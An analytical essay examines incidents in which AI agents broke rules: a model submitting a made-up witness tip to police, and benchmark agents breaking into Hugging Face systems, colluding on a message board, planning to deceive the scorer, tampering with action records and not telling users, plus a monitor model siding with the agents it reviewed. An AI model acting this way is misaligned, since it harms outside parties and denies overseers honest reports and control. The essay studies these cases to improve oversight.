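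Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, sent police a tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out examples of things a user might do on web pages. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the model found a Philadelphia police page about the case and submitted a tip claiming to recall someone near the scene. The police system marked the tip as spam. Few people would think to state a rule against making up a police tip. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that the model's instructions banned several sensitive actions but not filling in forms.

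The tip also broke the truth norm, because Claude had seen nobody near the scene. But Claude may have written it as sample text, much as an actor says untrue lines, without realizing that real police would take it as a witness's statement. Its reasoning just before it sent the form would be the best evidence of whether it did.

The Hugging Face agents look more like cases of a rule that something else outweighed. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. So agents mostly turned to the board when they couldn't succeed by keeping the rule. We would expect this if they weighed the rule against the benefit of breaking it, but also if agents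 with easier tasks finished before they had any reason to look for help.

The agent that wrote "peers doing it" resembles an applicant who condemns bribery but pays bribes because most others do. A model that had only learned to copy the other agents would behave the same way.

OpenAI's report adds a cause that doesn't depend on the agent weighing anything at the time. During training, some agents found ways to copy hidden answers or get past restrictions and received rewards for it, and such behaviour became more common as training went on. An agent with this habit might attack regardless of what it wrote about scope, so its mention of scope would be only a recitation.

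OpenAI later found that a model could become over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. So training alone did not determine the behaviour. But because the software and the instructions changed together, the comparison doesn't show that the model gave the instructions more weight.

A transcript alone is not enough to decide between the readings. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that companies keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about an agent's tools. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* reports building more than 20 test settings and stresses the need to rule out ambiguity, conflicting instructions and confusion. The Slack case involved conflicting instructions. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able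 to tell?*, closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly found benign explanations.

The most useful step would be to restart an agent many times from just before the breach, with one thing changed. METR couldn't do this with the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

### How far to trust written reasoning

The agents don't seem to have written their reasoning to impress anyone. They openly planned how to deceive the scorer, and although at least 20% of them showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, they didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on what models write there. If training had rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, we could learn very little from reasoning that looked innocent.

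But candid reasoning can be incomplete. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models solved examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, and their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. People also sincerely explain their behaviour in ways that leave out what influenced them. So an agent that writes "task impossible, peers doing it" may be naming its reasons, or writing a plausible sentence before doing what its training had already made likely.

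An agent's written reasoning is therefore better evidence that it had processed a rule than of why it broke the rule. If an agent writes that the user authorised only one server, it must have had that information. To learn whether the peers it cited as an excuse influenced its behaviour, we would have to run the same task without them.

The published record also has gaps. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search most of the transcripts, and agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent gave a harmful change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, the first analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that it was less worrying because the other agents had approved it. OpenAI's report can't fill these gaps because, according to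 *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, it contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models.

### People also break norms they hold

Muhammad considers the objection that many people would hedge as Claude did if someone asked them the same three questions. He replies that other people can hold a person to what she said and make her revise it permanently, whereas nothing binds Claude to its earlier answers. This reply protects his conclusion but makes the dialogue almost irrelevant, because even if Claude had plainly withdrawn its claim, nothing would have bound it to the withdrawal.

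The comparison with people matters more for the agents because a single lapse proves little about a person or an agent. A man who believes in paying his taxes may still leave a cash job off his return. He may then admit it when he could keep quiet, pay what he owes, and declare the next cash job.

The Hugging Face agents acknowledged in their reasoning that they were going beyond their task, but METR found none that tried to tell a human. It searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task, and one wrote, "We can notify? No user." METR notes that the agents didn't look for a way to report. The lack of an obvious one is a weak excuse, because they had found several ways to reach the internet without permission.

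The agents' treatment of one another showed signs of a norm that were missing from their treatment of the user and Hugging Face. Agents that set off false alarms apologised and corrected the mistake. One agent had promised to risk its own task in an experiment for the group, then tried to put it off. When another agent pressed it to keep its word, it decided to go ahead, writing that "continuity and fairness says go", though METR isn't sure that it followed through.

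This behavior also has less flattering explanations. Agents may correct false alarms because doing so keeps shared information useful. Those that volunteered for risky experiments often believed their own task was already lost, so they had little to give up. The other agents were also present to object, while the user was not, so it is hard to tell whether an agent was respecting a promise or responding to pressure.

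The companies did most of the repair in these cases. OpenAI withdrew the GitHub submission, although other people had already used the result. It also paused the model and changed its training. Anthropic stopped running some of its tests and moved others offline. An agent can't make amends after its run has ended, and a new run usually starts without memory of the old one, so a test of whether an agent changes its conduct has to take place within a single run.

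A tester could pause an agent after a breach, give it an easy way to tell the user, and offer no reward for doing so. The tester could then give it another impossible task. If the agent reported the breach, undid what it could and returned the second task unsolved, it would be acting much like the man who declares his next cash job.
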